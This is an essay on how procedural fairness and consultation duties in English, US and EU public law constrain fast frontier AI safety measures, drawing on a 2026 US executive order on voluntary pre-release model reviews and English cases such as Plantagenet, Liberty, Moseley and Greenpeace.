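# How procedural fairness duties constrain fast AI safety policymaking

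## How governments make AI safety policy quickly, and how courts review it

Procedural fairness is the part of public law that governs how a public body reaches a decision, rather than what it decides. It includes duties to consult people before settling a policy, to warn any person or company a decision will harm, to hear their response and, in some cases, to give reasons. Courts developed these duties in disputes over matters such as hospital closures, prisoners' release and building projects, where the decision could usually wait a few extra weeks.

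Procedural fairness duties are harder to meet in safety policy for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer may plan to release a model within weeks of finishing it, and evidence that the model is dangerous may appear only in the last tests. A public consultation commonly takes two or three months. Governments have therefore looked for quicker policy instruments. How much fairness duties slow governments down depends a good deal on which instrument they choose and which courts have the final say.

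In England, courts enforce these duties through judicial review, which checks whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The judge does not decide whether the policy was wise, and a minister who loses can often take the same decision again by a proper process. A claimant needs the court's permission to proceed and must show a "sufficient interest" in the matter. A company directly affected by a measure will easily pass that test, and judges have also allowed trade associations and campaign groups to bring claims. The claimant must file promptly and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arose, so a claim filed within three months may still be too late if it was not prompt.

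In a 1984 case about a ban on trade unions at the intelligence agency GCHQ, Lord Diplock sorted the grounds of judicial review into three categories that lawyers still use. Illegality means that the public body lacked the power to do what it did, or misunderstood the power it had. A minister who used a statute about telephone equipment to halt the release of an AI model would probably lose on this ground. Irrationality means that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached the decision, or that the reasoning behind it is incoherent. Unfairness, which Lord Diplock called procedural impropriety, covers a failure to follow the steps that a statute or the common law requires.

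How much judges defer to ministers depends on the ground of review. On irrationality, they allow wide latitude, especially where the decision depends on a technical prediction or a security risk. On fairness, they decide what the law required without deferring to the minister's view. A company whose real complaint is that a safety measure is mistaken will therefore often have a better chance if it challenges the procedure.

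The United States has put much of this into a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before making a rule final, a federal agency must normally publish the proposal and consider the public's comments, a process called notice and comment. A court can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the agency has not reasonably explained it. Claimants generally have six years to sue, compared with three months in England. But they can use the Act to challenge only "final agency action", a step that completes the agency's decision-making and carries legal consequences. The Act also does not cover the President, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. Executive orders are therefore outside the Act, but the departments that carry them out are still subject to it.

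The EU courts in Luxembourg can annul acts of the EU institutions for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or other EU law, or misuse of powers. Challenges must be brought within two months. A company can easily challenge a decision addressed to it, but to challenge general legislation it must show that the legislation concerns it "directly and individually", a test few private claimants pass. The test is easier for non-legislative rules that need no further implementing step. Recommendations and opinions cannot be challenged this way.

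### The forms a fast measure can take

A government that wants to act on a frontier model has roughly five instruments. They differ in speed, in whether they need a statutory power, and in how open they are to legal challenge.

| Form | Speed and legal basis | Exposure to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Days to weeks; needs no statutory power | Low: it binds nobody, so a court finds little to cancel |
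| Guidance | Days to weeks; usually needs no statutory power | Low to moderate: the risk rises if the guidance misstates the law or officials treat it as binding |
| Order against one company | Hours to days, if a statute allows it | High: the company has standing, a motive to sue and a strong claim to a hearing |
| Regulations for all developers | Weeks to months, if a statute allows them | High: English courts can quash them, and duties to consult often apply |
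| Bill | Usually months, occasionally days | Very low in England: courts do not question proceedings in Parliament and cannot quash an Act |

The more a measure compels companies, the more exposed it usually is to judicial review, but a bill is the exception. A bill can also pass quickly. In April 2025 Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, but that took a Saturday recall and a government with a large majority, and ministers cannot count on either for every model release. They are therefore tempted to start with a voluntary scheme, at the top of the table.

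### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, took that course. It came after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described a leaked draft under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, telling reporters that he disliked "certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), repeated reports that David Sacks,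 formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had raised concerns.

The version that Trump signed twelve days later cut the period to 30 days. The administration had reportedly also considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. The delay happened because the President changed his mind, not because of a court or a duty to consult.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide which models count as covered. The order's text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets the early access period at up to 30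 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". Many news accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, but the wait before public release might be longer if the developer gives partners access first.

On Monday 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The next day, officials met a wider group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini described that meeting as a review of the "current draft" and could not establish whether the text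 was final (*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials told the companies that the first round of tests would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Gao, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026).

Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies were to receive the framework's details and that the order does not require their publication. On 4 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Their letter asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days on the process and standards for restricting a model (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

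A claimant would struggle to find anything here that a court could review. The order is the President's act, so the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to it. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any law, and those that take part have agreed to the terms. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government. Such clauses are standard. They prevent a company from suing to enforce the order's promises, but they do not protect an agency that breaks some other law.

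Outsiders are in an even weaker position. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the framework was private, but a company that has received no decision has nothing obvious to challenge. A Freedom of Information Act request may be more promising, since the framework is unclassified and courts can review a refusal to disclose it. But agencies can withhold confidential business information, and a text negotiated with developers may contain a fair amount of it.

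### Whether the framework is voluntary in practice

Critics reply that this argument takes the word "voluntary" too literally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that has consistently opposed the administration, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now controls the release of frontier models through what is in effect a licence. It bases this claim largely on a sequence of events in June and July.

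On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power Blog described the letter as secret and issued without warning. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

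On 26 June, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. It released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration agreed. Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that the White House was also publicly pressing Meta to sign up for pre-release reviews. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House regards its model as a national security risk.

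The sequence is good evidence that developers have reason to fear the consequences of saying no, but weaker evidence that the framework compels them. The framework did not exist in June, so the Commerce letter cannot have been punishment for Anthropic staying out of it, and the letter's legal authority came from export-control law, not from the order. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, read the order as leaving developers in control of their release dates. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to an executive that exercises such power without published rules or a way to challenge it in court.

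Courts can treat a programme labelled voluntary as binding when they have proof of a threat. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a "cooperative" programme for workplaces with high injury rates. Employers who adopted safety measures beyond those the law required would face far fewer inspections, and those who declined could expect a thorough one. The court held that the programme was in effect a binding rule and struck it down because the agency had skipped notice and comment. That case is hard to apply to the 2026 framework because the labour agency had written its threat into a public directive, whereas nobody outside the group of participants can tell whether the AI framework penalises refusal.

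English courts have also looked at substance rather than legal form. In the *Datafin* case of 1987, the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, which then had no statutory powers, because the Panel performed a public function and other institutions would act on its rulings. An English AI scheme would therefore not be immune from review merely because it had no legal force. A claimant would still need to identify a decision with real consequences, and a mere request is unlikely to qualify.

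Pressure to join a voluntary scheme matters legally mostly through the instrument that creates it. If the threat behind the scheme is an export-control letter, a company would challenge the letter, which is a targeted measure, meaning one aimed at a single named company. (Anthropic has gone to court over a different targeted measure, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.) WilmerHale also expected the framework's terms to be included in procurement standards and contracts, which would give companies more to lose by refusing and give courts something more concrete to review.

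### The United Kingdom and the ten-day example

British ministers have less to threaten developers with. The UK has no statute on frontier AI, a gap that a House of Commons committee has examined in a report on AI safety powers. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ministers do have powers over exports, company takeovers and civil emergencies, but Parliament wrote those laws for other purposes, and a minister who stretched one of them to stop a model's release would invite a court challenge for illegality. For now, ministers' quick options are mostly requests and guidance.

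An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. Government testers tell a minister that a model due for release in ten days gives real help in attacking the software that runs power grids. The minister has four options:

- ask the developer to wait;
- order that developer to wait;
- make regulations that bind all developers;
- introduce a bill.

Suppose a minister has ten days to act on safety concerns about an AI model before its release. The minister could send the developer a request the same afternoon, but the developer would be free to refuse it. An order would bind the developer, but would single it out while its competitors carried on. Regulations would treat every developer alike, but the government would have to draft them in a few days, and they would cover companies whose models have not yet raised concerns. A bill would give the minister the firmest legal footing, if Parliament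 could pass it before the release date.

An order or regulations would also need statutory authority. Without it, they would fail for illegality, and a court would not need to consider fairness. The example therefore assumes that Parliament has already given the minister the necessary powers, so only the procedure for using them is in doubt.

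## When a government must consult before it acts

English common law, which judges have built up case by case, contains no general duty to consult the people a decision will affect, so a minister with the power to make an order or regulations does not automatically have to consult anyone first. In *The National Council for Civil Liberties* (2025), Lord Justice Underhill restated this rule "for better or for worse" and stressed that it covers ministers who are preparing legislation, including regulations. Lord Justice Sedley had explained in *BAPIO Action* (2007) that a general duty would conflict with the separation of powers and with a government's freedom to make policy and change its mind.

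### The four routes to a duty

Lawyers usually take the list of exceptions from *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury King Richard III. Archaeologists had found the king's remains under a car park in Leicester, and the Justice Secretary had licensed the city's university to exhume and rebury them. A company representing people who claimed kinship with the king argued that the minister should have consulted first. The High Court rejected the claim and set out four circumstances in which a public body must consult:

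- statute: legislation requires the body to consult;
- promise: the body has said that it will consult;
- established practice: the body has consistently consulted on decisions of this kind;
- conspicuous unfairness: in an exceptional case, a failure to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

Some judges count three routes instead of four because they treat promise and practice together as forms of legitimate expectation, but this makes no practical difference.

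A duty to consult is easiest to recognise when it comes from statute. The Online Safety Act 2023, for example, requires the regulator Ofcom to consult representatives of online services, their users and children when it drafts a code of practice. In February 2026 the government announced that it would amend a crime bill to bring all AI chatbots within that Act's duties on illegal content. Ministers who extend such duties by regulations must consult whomever the parent Act names. If the Act names nobody, a chatbot company has to rely on one of the other three sources of the duty.

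Courts are wary of adding to a duty that Parliament has already spelled out. In *BMA v HM Treasury* (2024), a dispute about public-sector pensions, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing held that when legislation contains substantial consultation duties and defines exactly when they apply, a court should be "very reluctant" to impose further duties without a "clear legal basis", according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW. This gives the drafters of a frontier AI statute a good deal of control. If they require ministers to consult the affected developers for a stated number of days, a campaign group will find it hard to persuade a court that ministers should have consulted the public as well. Claimants have more room to argue for a duty to consult when the statute does not mention consultation.

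### A small and identifiable group

The Court of Appeal found an exceptional duty to consult in *BUJ v Bromley* on 10 July 2026. Bromley council in south London had decided to close an adult education centre used by 99 people with learning difficulties and disabilities, and to use the site for housing. It had appraised nine options without consulting the users. The claimant had attended four days a week for about fourteen years, and a social care assessment had found that he was at risk of becoming isolated.

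In *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley*, as reported in the *Solicitors Journal*, Lord Justice Dingemans accepted that there is no general duty to consult. But the users of the centre facing closure were few and easy to identify, and for some of them it was the main part of their lives outside the home. He held that the duty to act fairly gave them a legitimate expectation of consultation, and that closing the centre without hearing them would be irrational. The court rejected the council's argument that claimants must also prove, as a separate requirement, that the failure to consult had harmed them, although it accepted that a process is unlikely to be unfair if nobody has lost anything by it. It quashed the council's decision.

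The reasoning does not fit neatly into the *Plantagenet* list. Goudie (2026), in *Consultation*, attributed the duty to fairness, rationality and legitimate expectation together, but the council had neither promised to consult nor, so far as the reports show, made a practice of it. The decision is closest to the conspicuous unfairness route, and it suggests that this route is somewhat wider than the word "exceptional" implies.

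It also follows an earlier case, *LH v Shropshire* (2014). Shropshire council had consulted properly on a general move from day centres to individual budgets, then chose which centres to close. The Court of Appeal held that the council also had to consult before closing a particular centre, according to Legal Action Group's *R (LH) v Shropshire Council*. The same distinction could matter for AI. In 2023 the British government spent twelve weeks consulting on an AI regulation white paper that proposed broad principles for existing regulators. If ministers owed developers a duty to consult on a power to delay releases, that consultation would not satisfy it.

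### When asking for views becomes a formal consultation

In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a public body that chooses to consult must do so properly, even if no law required the consultation. This means following the Gunning principles, the four English tests of a fair consultation. Claimants who cannot show a duty to consult therefore often argue that the government consulted voluntarily but did it badly. Two recent decisions have made that argument much harder to win.

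The earlier case, *Eveleigh* (2023), concerned a survey of disabled people. In January 2021 the government published a 67-page online questionnaire to help it write a National Disability Strategy. It listed the survey on a "Consultation Hub" and promised that the answers would inform the strategy. Most of the 113 questions were multiple choice, and only four allowed free-text answers. The survey did not describe any of the policies that the strategy might include. About 14,000 people responded. A High Court judge held that the survey was a consultation and that it was unlawful because people could not respond sensibly to proposals they had not seen.

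The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In *SSWP and Eveleigh and others (formerly Binder and others)*, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing (2023) held that the word "consultation" has no legal effect in itself. The Gunning principles apply only where a public body is considering a specific decision that is likely to affect a particular person or defined group directly, usually for the worse. The proposal must be open enough for the responses to change it, but definite enough for the body to explain it. The principles did not apply to the disability survey because officials were still collecting information to write a proposal.

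Governments often ask for views on AI in much the same way. A call for evidence on "the risks of frontier models" would probably be treated like the disability survey, while a draft regulation requiring developers to wait 30 days before release would be specific enough to be treated differently. The judges left open whether a voluntary consultation must meet the same standards as a compulsory one. Lord Justice Bean doubted that it should, whereas Lady Justice Laing found it hard to see why it should not, at least for a specific decision of this kind.

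### Liberty and the talks with the police

The second decision, *Liberty v Home Secretary*, is the closest the English courts have come to considering a minister who makes rules quickly after talking to only one side. Under the Public Order Act 1986, police can impose conditions on a protest if they reasonably believe it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Breaking a condition can be a crime. In 2022 Parliament gave the Home Secretary power to make regulations about the meaning of that phrase.

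That autumn, protesters from the environmental group Just Stop Oil disrupted the Dartford Crossing and then the M25, the motorway around London. On 1 December the Prime Minister called a meeting in Downing Street with the Home Secretary, prosecutors, the Mayor of London and senior police officers, and asked the police what they needed. Their first request was a statutory definition of serious disruption, which the Prime Minister wanted as soon as possible.

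On 6 December, officials sent instructions to the government's lawyers and copied them to the police, and they held a meeting on the details the next day. On 15 December they sent the police draft clauses with eight questions, which the police answered on 21 December. The officials did not invite any organisation that could speak for protesters.

The government first tried to use a bill to let police treat disruption as "serious" if it was "more than minor", but the House of Lords rejected the change in February 2023. Ministers then made substantially the same change by regulations, which took effect on 15 June.

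The campaign group Liberty challenged the regulations, arguing that the December talks were a voluntary consultation and that consulting only one side was unfair. It relied on the test in *Eveleigh*, because the government had a definite proposal that would affect an identifiable group and could still be changed. It did not argue that any of the four *Plantagenet* routes applied. In May 2024 the High Court agreed with Liberty. It gave eight reasons why fairness required a balanced consultation, including that the change exposed protesters to criminal penalties and that hearing from their side would not have been onerous.

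The Court of Appeal disagreed a year later. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that an exercise must have the features identified in *Eveleigh* before the Gunning principles can apply, but not that every exercise with those features is a formal consultation. Otherwise, a minister who discussed a draft with any outside body would have to consult everyone else with a stake in it, and the limits set by *Plantagenet* would have very little effect. He said judges should look at the purpose and character of the exercise as a whole. The government had asked the police, who are an arm of the state, whether the new definition would work in practice. It had not set out to hear arguments for and against the change, and he called the process "essentially intra-governmental".

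The Home Office had described the police as "consulted" in a draft memorandum for Parliament, but this made little difference. The final version added that the government had carried out "targeted engagement", and the judge inferred that officials had noticed the legal risk between the two versions.

He also relied on a 2013 case in which the Justice Secretary had talked to insurers, but not lawyers, about cutting lawyers' fees. In that case, Lord Justice Elias held that government would "grind to a halt" if ministers who met one interest group had to give its opponents equal time. The insurers were private companies, so one-sided talks can fall outside the fairness rules even when the favoured side is not part of the state. On this reasoning, the American government's decision to show its draft AI framework to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before smaller laboratories would probably have been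 lawful in England.

The case does not show that urgency excuses a government from consulting. A commentary in Local Government Lawyer listed the government's urgency among the points that the court emphasised, but the judgment mentions the Prime Minister's wish for speed when it sets out the facts, not in its reasons for finding that there was no formal consultation. Ministers who had spent a year talking only to the police would presumably have won on the same point.

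Ministers lost the regulations anyway, because both courts held that the Home Secretary had exceeded the power Parliament had given. "Serious" refers to a high level of disruption and "more than minor" to a low one, and a power to define a word does not allow a minister to replace it with something close to its opposite. The power was also a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers amend an Act by regulations, and judges read such powers narrowly when their scope is in doubt. If ministers use such a power to extend an AI statute, the wording of the power may limit them more than any duty to consult.

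### Why no duty arises before a bill

A government worried about consultation can legislate through a bill instead. The High Court considered how far this protects ministers in *Greyhound Board v Welsh Ministers*, decided on 20 March 2026. In February 2025 the Deputy First Minister of Wales told the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, that the time had come to move to ban greyhound racing. The Greyhound Board, which represents the industry, filed a claim in May, arguing that ministers had earlier said they would consult before changing policy on the sport. The government replied that it had consulted on its proposal at the time, which was to license racing, and that no proposal for a ban had existed then.

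Ministers introduced the bill in September, while the claim was still waiting for a judge's permission to proceed. In December the Board asked to challenge the decision to introduce the bill as well. By then the bill had completed two of its four stages. It passed the third stage on the first day of the court hearing and the fourth three days before judgment.

In *Greyhound Board v Welsh Ministers*, Lord Justice Lewis and Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026) dismissed the Board's claim. The Board's best argument was that the minister had acted as a member of the government, whose decisions courts can ordinarily review. The judges agreed that the minister had acted in that role but thought this was irrelevant, because introducing a bill is the first step in the legislature's own proceedings.

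They gave several reasons why a court should not attach a duty to consult to that step. The Senedd has its own ways of hearing from the people a bill affects, and it decides what evidence to take and for how long. A representative of the Board had given evidence to a committee. Under the statute that set up the Senedd, a flaw in its proceedings cannot invalidate an Act, so it would be odd if the same flaw could stop a bill. Under the same statute, only the government's law officers can challenge a bill before it becomes law, on limited grounds and within four weeks of its passing.

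Judges had reached the same result in cases about the UK Parliament. The Board argued that those cases were different because parliamentary privilege protects Westminster but not the Senedd. The judges replied that the Westminster cases also rested on the separation of powers, which protects both legislatures. A bill on frontier AI introduced at Westminster would therefore have at least as much protection as one introduced in the Senedd.

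The judges declined to rule on the minister's original statement. Since the bill was lawfully before the Senedd, they thought a ruling on the earlier statement would achieve nothing and would interfere with the legislature's work. Both reasons depend on the bill having been introduced, so they do not fully settle what would happen if a court heard the claim earlier. But the Board filed its claim four months before the bill was introduced and still did not get a hearing in time, and a government with a bill ready can usually introduce it sooner than that.

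The High Court's *Order* (2026) gave the Board until 1 April to seek permission to appeal. After the judgment, the Board's chief executive, Mark Bird, complained that ministers had ignored officials' advice that they lacked the evidence or consultation to justify a ban (Newman, 2026, *GBGB responds to the judgement of the Judicial Review in Wales*). The ban nonetheless went ahead. By September the group overseeing its implementation had published its first report, and a rescue charity was pressing for the earliest possible end date (Mansfield, 2026, *Greyhound rescue charity calls for earliest possible end to racing in Wales*).

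### The United States: consultation as the default

American law starts from the opposite presumption, with the Administrative Procedure Act requiring notice and comment by default for binding rules. The agency must also explain the final rule, which normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. The duty is owed to everyone, so a company does not have to show a promise, a practice or unusual unfairness.

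The Act's exemptions include general statements of policy, rules that only interpret existing law, and military and foreign affairs functions. Agencies can also skip the procedure for "good cause". As in *BMA*, courts generally cannot add steps of their own. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, that they generally cannot require more of a rulemaking agency than Congress did.

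In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. The department was supposed to act within 90 days. It collected some information by survey, but did not publish a proposed rule for regular reporting until September 2024, with 30 days for comment. Rules under the Act are exempt from the general rulemaking procedure but have their own minimum comment period. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The comment period accounted for one month of a delay of well over a year, so most of the lost time had other causes.

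In January 2025 the same department moved much faster on the other measure. Its "AI diffusion" rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the numerical values that make a trained model work) of the most capable closed models. The department issued a binding rule and invited comments afterwards, which it could do because Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, it announced that it would rescind it. The department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic also relied on export-control law. The American duty to consult is broad, but it does not cover the powers officials are most likely to use when they regard a model as a security threat.

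### The European Union

The EU falls between the two. Under the Treaty on European Union, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned". A protocol to the EU treaties requires it to consult widely before proposing legislation, except in cases of exceptional urgency, when it must explain why it did not. The Commission's guidelines normally allow twelve weeks for a public consultation on a major proposal.

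Private companies have trouble enforcing any of this in court. In *Atlanta* (1999), the Court of Justice held that the right to a hearing applies to administrative decisions about a particular person but not to the making of general legislation. Complaints tend to go instead to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot cancel a law. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals it treated as urgent, including one to cut companies' sustainability reporting.

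The AI Act of 2024 contains narrower duties. The Commission can change the technical thresholds for deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" by adopting further rules, known as delegated acts. It must first consult experts appointed by the member states, but it has no equivalent duty to consult developers. The Commission's AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models to help draft the code of practice that developers can use to comply. It chose to do so, and close to a thousand participants joined the drafting process, which ended with a published code in July 2025. The Commission separately spent a month consulting on guidelines about which companies the rules cover.

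### The routes and the ten-day example

In the ten-day example, the minister has no duty to consult before asking the developer to wait or introducing a bill. An order against that developer raises a different issue, the right of a named company to a hearing. Regulations for all developers are the difficult option. If the Act giving the power does not mention consultation, and ministers have made no promise and have no settled practice of consulting, the developers would have to rely on fairness. *Bromley* gives them an argument, because there are only a handful of them, the government's testers already know whom to contact, and the regulations would affect their business directly. A court would find it much easier to recognise a duty to consult five companies than a duty to consult everyone who uses AI.

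I think the developers would still lose. Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026* lists warning signs from *Bromley*, including vulnerable users and the closure of services central to people's daily lives. Neither applies to a well-funded company facing a short product delay. The regulations are also legislation, where judges are most reluctant to find a duty to consult, and they would bind future developers as well as current ones.

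The minister could discuss the draft with the testers, and probably with one or two developers, without starting a formal consultation. Sending it to every developer and asking for arguments for and against would be fairer, but it would look much more like a formal consultation. The minister would then have to give the developers adequate time to respond, and has at most ten days in which to do so.

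## What makes a consultation lawful or unlawful

The English tests of a fair consultation began as one barrister's argument about school closures. Brent council in London had decided to close two schools, and parents complained that it had not consulted them properly. In 1985 their barrister, Stephen Sedley, proposed four requirements for any consultation. Mr Justice Hodgson accepted them and quashed the closures. Sedley later became the appeal judge who gave the leading judgment in *BAPIO*, and in 2014 the Supreme Court endorsed his four tests. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after one of the parents:

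- Formative stage: the public body must consult "when proposals are still at a formative stage".
- Enough information: it must give "sufficient reasons for any proposal to permit of intelligent consideration and response".
- Enough time: it must give people adequate time to consider the proposal and respond.
- Conscientious consideration: it must take the responses conscientiously into account when it finalises the proposal.

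A claimant has to show more than a flaw in the consultation. Mr Justice Sullivan (2007), in *Greenpeace Ltd v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, said that when a court finds a consultation unlawful, it has usually found that something went "clearly and radically wrong". Public bodies have a lot of freedom in how they consult, and a judge will not intervene just because a better consultation was possible. But unfairness to a single group of consultees can be enough to make a consultation unlawful.

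### Alternatives the public body has already rejected

*Moseley v Haringey* (2014) concerned what a public body must say about options it does not favour. Until April 2013 central government funded a benefit that relieved poorer households of council tax, the local property tax. It then cut the funding by about 10 per cent and told each council to design its own scheme, after consulting the people likely to have an interest in it.

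Haringey council in north London proposed to pass the whole shortfall on to claimants of working age, who would lose about a fifth of their support. It delivered a booklet and a questionnaire to all 36,000 households receiving the benefit. The booklet presented the loss as the automatic result of the government's cut and did not mention that Haringey could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves of £76.8 million. Across England, 58 per cent of councils used measures like these to absorb some or all of the shortfall.

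The lower courts had ruled for Haringey because the alternatives would have been reasonably obvious to residents. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey*, Lord Wilson (2014) replied that even if residents could have guessed the alternatives, they could not have guessed why the council had rejected them, and that the booklet had told them, in effect, that the alternatives were irrelevant. Fairness required the council to refer briefly to the other options and its reasons for rejecting them. Birmingham council had done this in a few lines, explaining that keeping the old level of support would mean raising council tax by about 4.4 per cent, cutting services, or some of both.

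The five judges agreed on the result but not entirely on the reasoning. Lord Reed thought that common-law fairness had little to do with a scheme affecting a whole borough. He relied instead on the purpose of the statute, which was to let the public take part in the decision. He reasoned that residents needed an outline of the realistic alternatives to give a sensible view. Lady Hale and Lord Clarke agreed with both judgments and saw very little difference between them.

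*Moseley* does not require a public body to consult on every option it has rejected. A few weeks before that decision, the Court of Appeal had considered a challenge by the aluminium producer Rusal to a London Metal Exchange consultation on rules to shorten queues at metal warehouses. The Exchange had left out an option it had already rejected. *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court* (Clayton, 2015) explains that the court held such an omission would be unfair only in exceptional cases. The court also held that judges must take into account what consultees already know, which in this case mattered because metal traders know a great deal about warehouses.

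The two decisions fit together because the amount a body must explain depends on whom it is consulting. Lord Wilson gave the example of the councils consulted in the 1940s about making Stevenage a "new town", which could respond to a less specific proposal than members of the public could, particularly poorer ones. He added that fairness tends to require more when a body plans to take away an existing benefit than when someone is applying for a new one. AI developers are more like the metal traders than the Haringey households, although a rule delaying their releases would also take away a freedom they now have.

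### Information that arrives too late

A consultation can also fail because people never see the facts the decision depends on. According to Thornton and Edwards in *Power hungry*, the British government said in a 2003 white paper that it did not propose to support new nuclear power stations, and promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing that position. It announced a review of energy policy in November 2005, published a consultation paper early the next year, and allowed twelve weeks for responses. In July 2006 it announced that new nuclear stations would be part of Britain's energy supply.

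Greenpeace challenged the decision and won in February 2007. The judge thought the paper was adequate as an "issues paper", which sets out questions at the start of a review, but it contained no proposal to support nuclear power. It also lacked usable information on the two most important subjects, the cost of new stations and the disposal of radioactive waste. World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* reported that this information emerged only after the consultation had closed. People had therefore responded without knowing what the government would rely on. The promise of the fullest consultation further weakened the government's case, because ministers could plainly have held a fuller one. According to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), the court granted a declaration that the government had breached Greenpeace's legitimate expectation.

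Alistair Darling, the Trade Secretary, said the government could appeal but would consult again instead, although there was "a race against time" with climate change.

| Date | Step | Months from judgment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Government announces support for new nuclear stations | 7 months before |
| 15 February 2007 | High Court rules the consultation unlawful | 0 |
| 23 May 2007 | Fresh consultation opens | 3 |
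| 10 October 2007 | Fresh consultation closes, after 20 weeks | 8 |
| 10 January 2008 | White paper again supports new nuclear stations | 11 |

The ruling therefore delayed the government by about eleven months, and the second announcement came eighteen months after the first. The final policy was the same. Some of this delay was avoidable, because the government's advisers on radioactive waste published their draft recommendations within weeks of the first consultation's closing date, and a short extension would have let people comment on them.

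The eleven-month delay mattered little to nuclear power, since Hinkley Point C, the first station to go ahead under the policy, is still under construction. The same delay to a frontier AI rule would be far more serious, because a leading developer may release several models in that time. A minister in a hurry has reason to worry about such a delay, but the *Greenpeace* timetable shows that most of it came from repeating the consultation.

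### A misleading account and a short deadline

In *Clifford*, decided in January 2025, the government gave people a proposal to respond to but described it misleadingly. The case concerned the Work Capability Assessment, which determines how much extra benefit people receive because of illness or disability and whether they must prepare for work. At the time, people in the group with the most serious limitations received an extra £390.06 a month and could choose whether to use the government's employment support.

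In September 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions proposed to tighten the rules for entering this group. Many people would lose the monthly payment and have to take part in work preparation or risk cuts to their benefits. The consultation paper presented the change as a way to give them support they were missing, and mentioned the £390.06 only in an annex. A simplified "Easy Read" version, meant for people with learning disabilities among others, did not mention the loss. It also said of one proposal that the government was "not going to force people to work", although compulsory activity was a possible result.

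Mr Justice Calver (2025), in *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, found that the department had also concealed one of its reasons for the change. Internal documents showed that saving money was at least as important to ministers as getting people into work. The department later estimated that the final proposals would affect 457,000 people, lead about 15,000 of them to find jobs, and cut spending by over £1.4 billion a year by 2028–29. Consultees had a right to know that savings were a main reason for the change, because that reason was likely to influence the decision.

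The government replied that nobody had shown they misunderstood the proposal, and that none of the 1,348 responses suggested a misunderstanding. The judge disagreed on the facts, since several charities had complained that the papers were unclear. He also pointed out that people who believe a proposal will help them may see no need to respond. The department therefore could not tell from the responses how many people it had misled.

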